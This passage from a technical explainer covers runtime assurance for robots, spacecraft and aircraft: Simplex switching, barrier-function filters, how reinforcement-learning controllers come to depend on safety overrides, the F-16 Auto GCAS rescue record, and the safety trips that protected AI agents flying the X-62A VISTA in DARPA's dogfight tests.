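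They also say that filters chatter, whereas Hobbs and colleagues say that filters eliminate chatter. Both can be right, depending on the measurements. With exact measurements and a valid barrier function, the filter's command varies smoothly with the state. With noisy measurements, each meter of error in the measured distance shifts the car's limit by $b\gamma/v$. At 20 meters per second and $\gamma = 5$, an error of 10 centimeters shifts the limit by only 0.125 meters per second squared. At 2 meters per second, the same error shifts it by 1.25 meters per second squared, enough for passengers to notice if the error changes from cycle to cycle. Lowering $\gamma$ reduces the shift proportionally.

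Blending two good commands can produce a bad one. If the primary steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, an equal mixture goes straight. The backup still prevents a collision by taking full control at the edge, but the machine may get stuck in front of the obstacle. Jäger and colleagues consider blended systems harder to certify because engineers have to analyze the behavior of every mixture.

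A switch with a fixed backup is easier to check than a filter, because its output is always one of two commands. On Jäger and colleagues' mobile robot, the switching logic took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. With a filter, the safety case also has to cover derivatives and usually a numerical solver. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports that advanced filters are difficult to program by hand, and its team built a software toolkit to help. Hobbs and colleagues consider Simplex closer to certification.

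### Using both

Dunlap and colleagues recommend switching where computing power is scarce, and filtering for physical tests and operations if the computer is fast enough. They prefer the explicit version of either method when engineers can define the safe set. These recommendations suit a primary controller that works well but often comes close to its limits. If the primary controller has failed, staying close to its commands has little value, so a latched switch is better.

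A system can also layer the two approaches, as Dunlap and colleagues propose. A filter or a quick switch handles ordinary corrections and returns control at once. If that layer can no longer ensure safety, or an operator wants to investigate strange behavior, a backup takes over and holds the spacecraft in a safe orbit until someone releases it. The last resort is something like the safe mode of many spacecraft, in which the craft points its solar panels at the Sun and its antenna at the Earth and waits for instructions.

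## How much performance does runtime assurance cost?

Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 20 meters per second. It can brake at 5 meters per second squared, but cautious engineers assume only 4. The backup controller therefore takes over about 50 meters from the wall, although the car could stop in 40, so the primary controller loses 10 meters of road. If the primary would have braked fully at 45 meters anyway, the takeover was also unnecessary.

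Lost states and needless takeovers are two of five costs, and engineers measure each one differently:

| Cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| States the primary may not use | Size of the proven recoverable region, compared with the largest region found by simulation or theory |
| Needless interventions | Interventions after which the primary, left alone in a simulation, would have stayed safe |
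| Task time lost under the backup | Share of cycles under the backup, time to finish, share of runs that reach the goal |
| Computation | Time per decision, and hours of preparation |
| Distorted learning | Success and rule violations with the mechanism on and then off |

*Conservatism* is the extent to which a mechanism intervenes when the primary controller would have stayed safe. The total number of interventions doesn't measure it, because a primary controller that often acts unsafely needs many. A *nuisance activation* is an intervention that the operator or mission did not need.

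### Retraining the network after a takeover

In the original Simplex designs, a primary that caused a takeover stayed disabled until somebody re-enabled it, so one mistake could cost the rest of the mission. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, made the takeover temporary and used it to correct the neural network responsible:

1. When the network proposes a command that would take the machine out of the recoverable region, the backup takes over. The rejected command goes into the training data with a large penalty.
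2. While the backup is in control, the network keeps computing commands that never reach the actuators. A simulation works out where each one would have led a step later, and the network learns from the result.
3. The switching logic returns control once the machine is far enough from the boundary, or once a simulation predicts no new takeover for a set number of steps.

Retraining doesn't weaken the guarantee, which never depended on the primary.

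Phan and colleagues tested the design on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The backup braked to a stop, turned to a safe heading and drove on until the network could resume. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and was in control for an average of about 16 seconds in each of those. They then ran the network alone from 1,000 starting positions, ending a run at the first unrecoverable command:

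| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After about 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

The retraining helped more than another 3 million samples of ordinary training did, probably because it concentrates on situations the rover meets. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the test shows improvement on only one course.

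A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas with a backup that turns off the insulin pump. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The average reward per run, a score for keeping blood sugar near its target, rose to 2.9 times its earlier value. A normal project should expect a smaller gain, because the team had deliberately undertrained the network.

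Simulating every rejected command takes computing time and an accurate model. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes a less demanding method, training on the commands the backup actually sent. Phan and colleagues had avoided this method because a network that imitates the backup may perform no better than the backup.

### Proving more states recoverable during operation

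Some takeovers happen only because the reachability analysis was too cautious to prove that the backup would recover the machine. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (2023), leave part of the proof until the primary needs it. When a command would lead outside the proven region, their system does the following:

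1. It enlarges the predicted state into a small box, so that the answer will also cover neighboring states.
2. It computes where the machine could go from that box with the backup in control.
3. If every path returns to the proven region without breaking a rule, or leads only to states that it has just checked, it adds the new states to the region and lets the command through.
4. Otherwise the backup takes over.

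Bak and colleagues used an online check to enlarge a pendulum's usable region, but the check repeats its computations each time the system returns to a state. The Graz method stores its proofs, so it needs fewer new ones as the region they cover grows to include the states that the primary controller usually visits.

An extended version, *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (2025), reports tests on two connected water tanks. With one primary controller that kept filling the tanks, the system soon needed no new proofs, but the backup kept closing the valve because the tanks were nearly full. Those takeovers were necessary, and a larger proven region could not have prevented them.

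The team also simulated a racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone tracks. The backup steers to the center of the track and stops, so a needless takeover is expensive. The first lap required many proofs, but later laps needed only about 40 each. The size of the box in step 1 made a large difference over 15,000 control cycles, or 7.5 laps, starting with no proven region:

| Box size | Takeovers | Successful extensions of the region |
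|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 123 | 2,945 |
| 0.5 | 142 | 1,329 |
| 0.75 | 189 | 1,133 |
| 1.0 | 268 | 803 |

A larger box covers more states with one proof, but the proof fails more often because it must hold for every state in the box. With the smallest box, the backup took over about once every 120 cycles, less than half as often as with the largest box.

On a desktop computer, the initial region took about 20 minutes to compute. The ordinary switching check took about 10 milliseconds. A new proof took up to a second, which is too long for many control loops. A slower system can let the backup take over while it computes the proof, then use the result next time. The racing model lets the car change speed instantly, so proofs for a real car would probably be harder.

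If the backup cannot save the car from some state, the 2025 version can search for a *patch*, a short sequence of commands that leads back to the proven region. Ten simulated laps with this repair took 4 hours on the Spielberg track and 18 hours on Silverstone. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore recommend making these repairs in a simulator before the system enters service.

### Do learned controllers come to depend on the override?

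In *reinforcement learning*, a network tries commands and learns from rewards. If runtime assurance corrects every unsafe command, the network can train without accidents, but it may never learn to avoid danger by itself.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 networks, or agents, to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. They compared explicit and implicit switches and filters, two learning algorithms and several ways of recording interventions in the training data, with ten random seeds for each combination. They ran every finished agent 100 times with runtime assurance and 100 times without it. These are the success rates for agents trained with an implicit switch and a learning algorithm called PPO:

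| Task | Penalty for interventions in training? | Success with the switch | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Some agents clearly depended on the switch, while others trained in the same way but with different random seeds did not. A penalty made dependence less likely but didn't always prevent it.

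Success rates may not show how much an agent depends on runtime assurance. In two-dimensional docking with an explicit switch, agents trained without a penalty docked in 85% of runs with the switch and 83% without it. But the switch intervened in an average of 242 of 349 steps, and when Hamilton and colleagues removed it, the agents broke a speed limit in 155 of 230 steps. Agents trained with a penalty caused about one intervention per run with the switch and broke about one limit per run without it. Their runs lasted about 710 steps, twice as long as the unpenalized agents' runs, so they gave up speed to avoid interventions.

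Recording the backup's command in the training data in place of the agent's worked worst. With PPO and the explicit switch, agents trained this way never docked, and the switch intervened in practically every step. Phan and colleagues got a similar result with a pendulum. After a million training steps, networks trained on the backup's substitute commands proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own unsafe commands did so in none. A network trained only on safe commands has no unsafe examples to learn from.

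Hamilton and colleagues concluded that the most reliable method overall was to train without runtime assurance and penalize rule violations. If training itself must be safe, they recommend an explicit switch with a penalty for interventions. Their evidence is stronger for PPO than for SAC, the other algorithm they tested. In two-dimensional docking with the explicit switch, no SAC setup succeeded in more than 6% of runs, possibly because the rewards had been tuned for PPO.

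Later work confirms the dependence and shows that a better penalty can remove most of it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training method | Success with a filter in use | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
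| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The safety reward penalized each proposed command for how far it broke the barrier condition and how much the filter had to change it. Without the filter, the robot trained with filtering alone did worse than one trained with no safety measures. Adding the reward almost closed the gap, and the team then ran a humanoid robot on real stairs with no filter, which saves computation but gives up the guarantee. Even after training with both the filter and the reward, removing the filter raised the failure rate in simulation from 1% to 7.3%.

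Overrides can speed up learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter helped a drifting car learn faster and earn higher rewards, and its corrections became smaller as training progressed. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that also choose how long to wait before their next command. Removing the override and its penalty shortened the average wait by between 21% and 46% on three simulated machines, so the controllers communicated more often for the same task. The experiment removed both together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

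### When is there no trade-off?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that safety filtering need not reduce the performance that a learned controller finally reaches. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states in which some controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. A *perfect filter* passes on every command that is certain to keep the machine in $\Omega^*$, and replaces every other command with one that does. The argument has two steps:

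1. A controller that always acts safely passes through the filter unchanged. The best result with the filter is therefore at least as good as that of the best safe controller.
2. Whatever controller sits behind the filter, the commands that reach the actuators are safe. The best result with the filter therefore can't be better than that of the best safe controller.

The best controller for the filtered machine earns the same expected total discounted reward, $V$, as the best safe controller ($V^*_{\text{filtered}} = V^*_{\text{safe}}$). A learning algorithm that finds the best controller for the filtered machine has therefore found the best safe controller, as long as the same filter stays in place afterward.

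The theorem compares the result with the best *safe* controller, so any performance lost to the safety rules themselves is not recovered. It also applies to the end of training and doesn't show how long training will take.

Its hardest condition to meet is a perfect filter. A typical filter keeps the system inside the recoverable region $R$ of one particular backup, which is usually smaller than $\Omega^*$. The same argument then guarantees only the best performance possible inside $R$, and more training can't recover the difference. A latched switch and a barrier filter with a low $\gamma$ also fail the condition, because both override some safe commands.

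The performance loss depends on where the task takes the machine. For example, a vehicle that cannot stop has to stay two turning radii from a wall beside it if its backup controller turns toward the wall. A network that has to patrol one radius from the wall therefore cannot do so, although moving straight ahead there is harmless. A backup that turns away from the wall would allow the whole patrol. If the task is in open space, the choice of backup does not affect performance.

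In an extreme case, the learned controller contributes very little. *Learning When to Act* reports that with a fixed time between commands for a pendulum, the override acted on 80.6% of steps and the system behaved like a conventional linear controller.

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving quickly around a circle inside four walls. With a filter that simulated braking to a stop, the car had no violations during training. Its final performance matched or exceeded that of two methods without a filter, and on the circle it learned faster because the filter prevented useless collisions. This is an easy case, though, because the car can get to safety almost anywhere by stopping.

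In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the theorem to games between two players who both keep to safe maneuvers. They tested the idea with four-legged robots that try to cross each other's line on a small field, where a robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In simulation, robots trained with a filter won more often than those trained with eight other safe-learning methods. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because the filters were learned approximations, but the result suggests that a good imperfect filter can be enough.

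Neither this work nor *FAITH* (2026), which also trains a controller through its filter, adds a separate safety penalty to the task reward. This approach and the seemingly conflicting advice of Hamilton and colleagues suit different plans for the finished system. If the filter will always be on, a controller can safely rely on it and may finish sooner, as the unpenalized docking agents did. If the filter might fail or operators might switch it off, a penalty is worth some lost speed.

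## What does the automatic ground collision system in fighter aircraft show?

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have passed out, lost their sense of which way is up, or become fixed on a target. In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these accidents. Auto GCAS is a form of runtime assurance in which the pilot is the primary controller and the backup is an autopilot that performs one fixed maneuver.

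### From terrain map to pull-up

Auto GCAS repeats this cycle throughout a flight:

1. It locates the aircraft by GPS and measures its altitude and motion.
2. It scans a stored map of terrain heights around the aircraft's present and projected positions.
3. It predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now.
4. It compares that path with the terrain plus a safety buffer.
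5. If the path is about to touch the buffer, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g) until the aircraft is clear.
6. It returns control to the pilot.

The switch is implicit because the system predicts the recovery during flight. When the aircraft is too slow to pull 5 g, the system allows for a weaker pull, down to 2 g.

The strength of the pull determines how late the system can act. Suppose an aircraft is diving at an angle $\gamma$ with its wings level. If it keeps a constant speed $v$ and immediately pulls $n$ times gravity $g$, the height it loses before leveling out is

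$$\Delta h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n - \cos\gamma}{n - 1}.$$

At 400 knots (206 meters per second) and a 30-degree dive, an F-16 pulling 5 g loses about 140 meters of altitude while pulling out of the dive. An aircraft limited to 2 g would lose about 540 meters. Large aircraft are therefore often better off turning away from a mountain than climbing over it. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) addresses this case.

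### Why preventing a crash comes third

The designers of Auto GCAS gave it three requirements, in this order:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or enter a dangerous situation.
2. *Do not interfere.* Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation without unwanted recoveries.
3. *Avoid collisions.*

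The first requirement affects what the system does when its sensor readings are uncertain. If a faulty sensor reported an upside-down aircraft as upright, the pull-up would send it into the ground. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to building such systems, Auto GCAS should turn itself off when it can't verify its orientation readings.

The second requirement outranks the third because pilots can switch the system off. An earlier US Navy system only gave warnings. Its false alarms eroded pilots' confidence, and many routinely disabled it before takeoff. Suppose an automatic system prevents 98% of ground collisions, and acting earlier would raise that to 99%. If the earlier recoveries annoyed 2% of pilots enough that they switched it off, the fleet would be less safe.

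In 1997, test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base flew toward the ground and triggered the automatic maneuver by hand to find out when a recovery becomes a nuisance. They repeated each run at progressively lower altitudes and rated their anxiety after each recovery. Engineers then related the ratings to the *time available*, the time left before the maneuver could no longer save the aircraft. The dividing line was 1.5 seconds, and pilots could regard a recovery as unnecessary if it began with more time than that available.

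Auto GCAS has both an earliest and a latest moment to act, while an ordinary Simplex switch has only a latest one. In the example dive, the aircraft descends 103 meters per second, or about 155 meters in 1.5 seconds. The system must take over between roughly 300 and 140 meters above the buffer.

An automatic recovery can use this narrow window because it needs no allowance for the pilot's reaction time. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to notice it, decide and pull up, so it often sounds when an alert pilot still has plenty of time. An automatic recovery can therefore be both safer and less annoying than a warning.

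The same requirement makes gentle safety filters a poor fit. A filter with a low $\gamma$ (the constant in the barrier condition, not the dive angle) starts correcting early and gradually, which a fighter pilot would experience as interference. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) defines a nuisance-free recovery as "timely and aggressive", meaning that the command must reach its allowed maximum and the lowest point of the aircraft's path must just touch the buffer. Altunkaya and Ozkol adapted a control barrier function to meet this definition by varying its behavior with pitch, bank and speed. The adapted function prevented a collision in 499 of 500 simulated F-16 dives.

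### An unconscious student and a faulty bombing program

The best-known rescue is that of the student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016, in a turn at more than 400 knots. Hobbs and colleagues give the altitudes:

| Altitude | Event |
|---|---|
| Over 17,000 feet | The turn becomes a dive after the student passes out |
| 12,500 feet | The instructor radios "two recover" from another aircraft |
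| Just above 11,000 feet | A cockpit voice warns "altitude, altitude" |
| 11,000 feet | The instructor repeats the order |
| 9,000 feet | The instructor shouts it a third time, as Auto GCAS takes over |
| About 8,000 feet | The cockpit voice changes to "pull up" |
| Less than 3,000 feet above the ground | The aircraft recovers |

Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force account, that the student was less than four seconds from death. Altunkaya and Ozkol cite research that puts the total incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds. The instructor did not know at first whether the student had woken up or the system had acted. After the flight, the cockpit display recording showed which had happened.

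A less famous rescue in 1995 is closer to the case of a learned controller, because the primary controller was a program. Engineers had developed automatic recovery in the 1980s to protect test pilots while an experimental F-16 flew automated bombing runs close to the ground. In the 1995 flight, an undetected failure made the bombing system start a 5 g barrel roll toward the ground from 500 feet.

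Auto GCAS took over at 420 feet, when the aircraft was diving at 13 degrees, banked past vertical and rolling further at 120 degrees per second. The aircraft leveled out 290 feet above the ground. The pilot reacted half a second after the system did. Analysis of the flight data showed that with this delay the aircraft would have lost another 475 feet, which would have put the recovery's lowest point 185 feet below ground level.

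### The record since 2014

The main test campaign ran from 2007 to 2010 and included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries. Shapiro reports no failures. If those recoveries had been a random sample of real emergencies, zero failures would put the failure rate below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. But the engineers chose the test conditions, so the rate in service could be higher.

The team also sorted past F-16 ground collisions into nine categories and flew 48 tests covering them. It concluded that Auto GCAS would have saved the pilot and aircraft in 98% of those accidents. Ground collisions account for about half of F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths, according to Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, an article from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system. If the 98% figure is right, Auto GCAS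 could prevent nearly three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

The official count of rescues has grown over time. Shapiro counted four aircraft and four pilots saved by May 2016. Wetsig counted ten aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest rescue in July 2020. The highest official figure, in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The last two pilot counts exceed the aircraft counts because some F-16s carry two people. The Air Force had expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life.

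Counting a rescue requires a judgment that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but past losses suggest the count is plausible. Suplisson reports that between 2000 and 2013 the US military lost 17 F-16s in accidents that Auto GCAS could have prevented, or about 1.2 a year. From late 2014 to July 2020 the system saved about 1.7 a year. The difference could be chance, or a few pilots might have recovered without help.

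FAA VAIL Project gives stronger evidence, reporting that F-16s had no accident of this type in the first eight years after installation. An equipped F-16 can still hit the ground. The Auto GCAS team counts an accident as preventable only if the aircraft was fully working and had its landing gear up, which excludes engine failures and landings short of the runway with the gear down. The system also can't help if the pilot has switched it off or if it has turned itself off because of a sensor fault.

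### From the Air Force to the Navy

The Air Force extended Auto GCAS to the F-35 in 2019, five years before the deadline Suplisson had reported. The Navy took longer. Its F/A-18s have had terrain warnings since the early 2000s, which had led to six documented rescues by October 2014. The Naval Safety Center also found a statistically significant fall in ground collisions.

The warning system predicts two recoveries, one that rolls level before pulling up and another that pulls at the current bank angle. It stays silent while either would still work, which reduces false alarms. But the pilot has to fly the recovery. In its 2026 budget request, quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), the Navy stated that an automatic system "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps" over two decades.

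The program manager for the Super Hornet, the newer version of the F/A-18, was directed to pursue automatic recovery around the time of the fiscal 2019 defense bill. He told Defense Daily that installation would not be difficult but that testing could be expensive, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground". In April 2026, *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reported successful tests of the Navy's own automatic version on older Hornets. The Navy has since decided to fit Auto GCAS to Super Hornets and to Growlers, their electronic-warfare variant, according to Aviation Week (2026).

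### Light aircraft and the nuisance problem

Small private aircraft could benefit even more. According to research for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), automatic recovery could prevent up to 26% of fatal accidents in general aviation, or about 110 deaths a year. A light aircraft can't pull up like a fighter, but it flies slowly enough to turn in a small space. NASA's version therefore predicts three recoveries: a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn. It waits until only one would still avoid the ground, then flies it. Having this small library of maneuvers lets the system wait longer than it could with only one.

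In a study for the FAA, Hook, Urban and colleagues tested NASA's ground collision avoidance software on a simulated Cessna 172 (*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, 2025). It protected the aircraft in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated situations. Many of the failures happened close to stalling speed in very mountainous terrain.

Researchers measured nuisance activations by replaying recorded flights from around Van Nuys airport in California. The pilots had no such system on board, so the flights are a good sample of normal flying. The software would have intervened unnecessarily at least once in 34% of 8,241 flight segments. It produced 6,757 activations in 3,377 hours, or two per hour.

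Most activations came near runways, often while pilots practiced repeated landings. The software already suppressed activations inside a rectangle around each known runway, which cut the total from 3,482 to 1,819 in one month's data. But aircraft lining up to land were often just outside the rectangle, where an automatic climb or turn could be dangerous.

The nuisance figure is approximate. The recordings contained only position, altitude and velocity, so Hook and colleagues had to reconstruct the bank angle, and they left out wind. Some activations came from errors in the recorded data, and several during emergency-landing practice were justified. Even so, the rate is far above what regulators would probably accept. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, an FAA-sponsored plan for approving such systems,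 propose these limits:

| Event | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Unneeded activation while cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Unneeded activation while flying continuously at the minimum clearance over mountains | 1 in 10 flight hours |
| Faulty activation that creates a collision risk, en route | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Faulty activation that creates a collision risk, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |

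Two activations an hour is 20 times the looser nuisance limit, although neither limit was written for landing practice. LeClair and colleagues had better results in their own flight tests, which used NASA software with a commercial autopilot. In 53 flights totaling 61 hours, they found few nuisance activations, and the system avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents. But the tests also revealed critical software deficiencies, and 61 hours is far too short to confirm a rate of one in 1,000.

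The limits allow for some failures because the system only has to improve on flying without it. LeClair and colleagues express this as a *risk ratio*:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{collisions it cannot prevent} + \text{collisions it fails to prevent} + \text{collisions it causes}}{\text{collisions without the system}}.$$

Suppose 100 aircraft would hit the ground without the system. With it, 23 do, because 20 of those accidents are outside its design, it fails to prevent two others and it causes one new one. The ratio of collisions with the system to collisions without it is 0.23, so the system prevents 77% of the deaths if each collision kills the same number of people. LeClair and colleagues still want a stricter limit on collisions that the system causes than on those it fails to prevent.

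### What carries over to learned controllers?

The basic arrangement also suits software controllers well. Auto GCAS doesn't need a model of the pilot's mind, and in 1995 it stopped a faulty program as effectively as it later rescued an unconscious student pilot. Its record is strong evidence that a simple, late takeover can work on a fast aircraft in service.

However, pilots rarely need the system. The Air Force has credited it with about a dozen rescues, although more than 600 F-16s carried it by 2016. Fear and training lead an alert pilot to recover before the last 1.5 seconds. A controller trained to minimize flight time may not recover that early, because the fastest route through mountains often passes close to the ridges. The controller may also come to depend on the override, as some of Hamilton and colleagues' simulated docking spacecraft did.

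The more often a backup is used, the more reliable each recovery has to be. Suppose a recovery succeeds 99.9% of the time. A pilot who needs it once in a career has a one in 1,000 chance of dying that way. A controller that triggers it 100 times per flight has about a 10% chance of crashing on each flight, if the failures are independent. A rescue system with an excellent record could therefore be too unreliable to use as a permanent limit on an aggressive controller.

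The order of priorities also depends on having a competent human in charge. Turning the system off when a sensor is doubtful makes sense if a trained pilot is still flying. If an unverified network is in control, turning it off removes the protection when the network may also be receiving bad data. It would be better to switch to a second backup that doesn't need the doubtful sensor. Unnecessary takeovers also matter less when there is no pilot who might get annoyed and switch the system off. Engineers can therefore make the takeover earlier and add margin, though this sacrifices some performance.

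A network would also need a different rule for returning control. A pilot who has regained consciousness will normally fly away from the ground, but a network that receives the same inputs again may repeat the dive, so a latched backup suits it better. Engineers would also have to test recoveries from a wider range of attitudes and speeds, because the nine accident categories behind the 98% figure describe human pilots' mistakes.

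## How have AI pilots been kept within limits in flight tests?

Since December 2022, AI programs have flown the X-62A VISTA in mock combat. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses to test experimental flight controls. It first flew in 1992 and is the only one built, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, so its engineers had to protect it from bad controllers long before neural networks flew it.

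### Safety trips

*Safety trips* protect the aircraft by monitoring over 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s. An upgrade in 2022 gave the aircraft enough computing power to run neural networks but left the trips unchanged.

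*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of what the trips may monitor, including airspeed, roll rate, g-force, the angle at which the wings meet the air, and how far and how fast the control surfaces move. The limits are tighter than what an F-16 can withstand, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover.

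The aircraft needs that room because it can't change its motion instantly. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. If the g-force is rising by 5 g per second and the aircraft takes 0.2 seconds to respond, the load will rise by another 1 g after the trip. A structure that can take 9 g therefore needs a trip at 8 g or below.

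In Simplex terms, the AI agent is the primary controller and the trips are a latched switch with limits fixed in advance. The backup is the F-16's ordinary flight controls, operated by a person. Nobody can verify a person as they would a program, so the arrangement has no complete proof of safety. Its strength is its long record of use. Weingarten (2004), in *Flight and Aerospace Research*, records 336 flight hours for VISTA under a contract that ran from 1994 to 1999, and another 450 hours by the end of 2001.

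### What the safety pilot still has to do

None of the example limits concerns another aircraft, the ground or the edge of the test range. Hobbs and Heiner's team analyzed a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly VISTA or a Learjet into formation with a crewed aircraft. They divided the protection into three layers:

| Layer | What it monitors | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety trips | The aircraft's own motion and loads | Turn off the experiment and give the safety pilot control |
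| Safety filter | Distance to the other aircraft and to the range boundary | Changes the network's command as little as possible |
| Safety pilot | Both of those distances, other traffic and any odd behavior | Takes over by hand |

The filter has to act before the aircraft reaches a trip limit, and its own corrections must not cause a trip. Otherwise the experiment would end whenever the filter intervened.

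An earlier VISTA project, Have Raider, had an automatic system for avoiding midair collisions, but the system only recorded when it would have acted. The safety pilot was the main protection.

Pilots also had an important role when AI agents began dogfighting, or fighting at close range. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the rules for breaking off a fight included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from a collision. A safety pilot can do little in that time, so the agents had to keep their distance largely by themselves. Neither account mentions an automatic monitor for separation.

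### The Air Combat Evolution flights

The dogfights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2019. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as suppliers of the first agents to fly.

The agents first flew between December 1 and 16, 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 test flights in that period, including some for its own program on longer-range combat. All the opponents were simulated. Dogfights against real F-16s with human pilots followed in 2023.

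The agents had learned by trial and error in simulation, where they consistently beat human pilots. But the simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft until it broke, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The developers added structural limits before the live flights. A trip could have stopped an overload in the air, but an agent that kept causing trips would have spent little time fighting. Hobbs and Heiner's team similarly recommend ending a training run whenever the simulated aircraft exceeds a trip limit.

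DARPA reported no major problems in the first flights, only "some differences" from simulation that it did not describe. In one example from Shield AI, pilots found the company's agent too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot, and suggested limiting its closing speed according to the distance to the target. Engineers added that limit to the agent's training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved in the next tests.

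### Revising an agent between flights

VISTA's safety case doesn't depend on the experimental software, so engineers can change that software without most of the usual verification. *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005), a brochure from Calspan, the company that supported the aircraft, advertised quick changes "without extensive Verification and Validation (V&V) testing".

In The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024), Shield AI says the team on DARPA's ACE program changed over 100,000 lines of software across 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In one four-week period, the team changed more than 30,000 lines and up to 8 million neural network parameters per agent. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that engineers could swap agents on the aircraft in minutes, and could revise an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours. DARPA skipped a planned stage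 with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more.

Shield AI calls this software "flight-critical", while Calspan described VISTA's simulation system as not critical to flight safety. Both descriptions make sense because the agent's software steers the aircraft, but the trips and the safety pilot are there to keep a software error from causing a crash.

The developers still tested their agents before flight. Shield AI, for example, tested first in simulation and then on the ground with real aircraft hardware. The flights' safety record therefore reflects this testing as well as the safety trips.

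### How often did the protection act?

According to Kohler, the safety pilots never had to use the AI's disengage switch during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they never had to take control in the earlier flights either. The magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights, but Kohler and Shield AI both give 21 as the total, which is more likely to be right.

Even if no pilot took over in any of the 21 flights, the true takeover rate could be as high as 13% per flight at the usual 95% confidence level. The agents also kept changing, so early flights are weak evidence about later versions. The automatic trips may have acted even if no pilot took over. None of these accounts gives the number of trips, which would be the best measure of how often the agents reached a limit.

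Secrecy makes the results harder to judge. The program manager declined to say who won the dogfights because that was classified, and Shield AI would not describe how the X-62A agents were developed. An agent that flies cautiously and loses might cause no safety trips, so outsiders can't tell how much the limits reduced performance.

### Filters tested with human pilots

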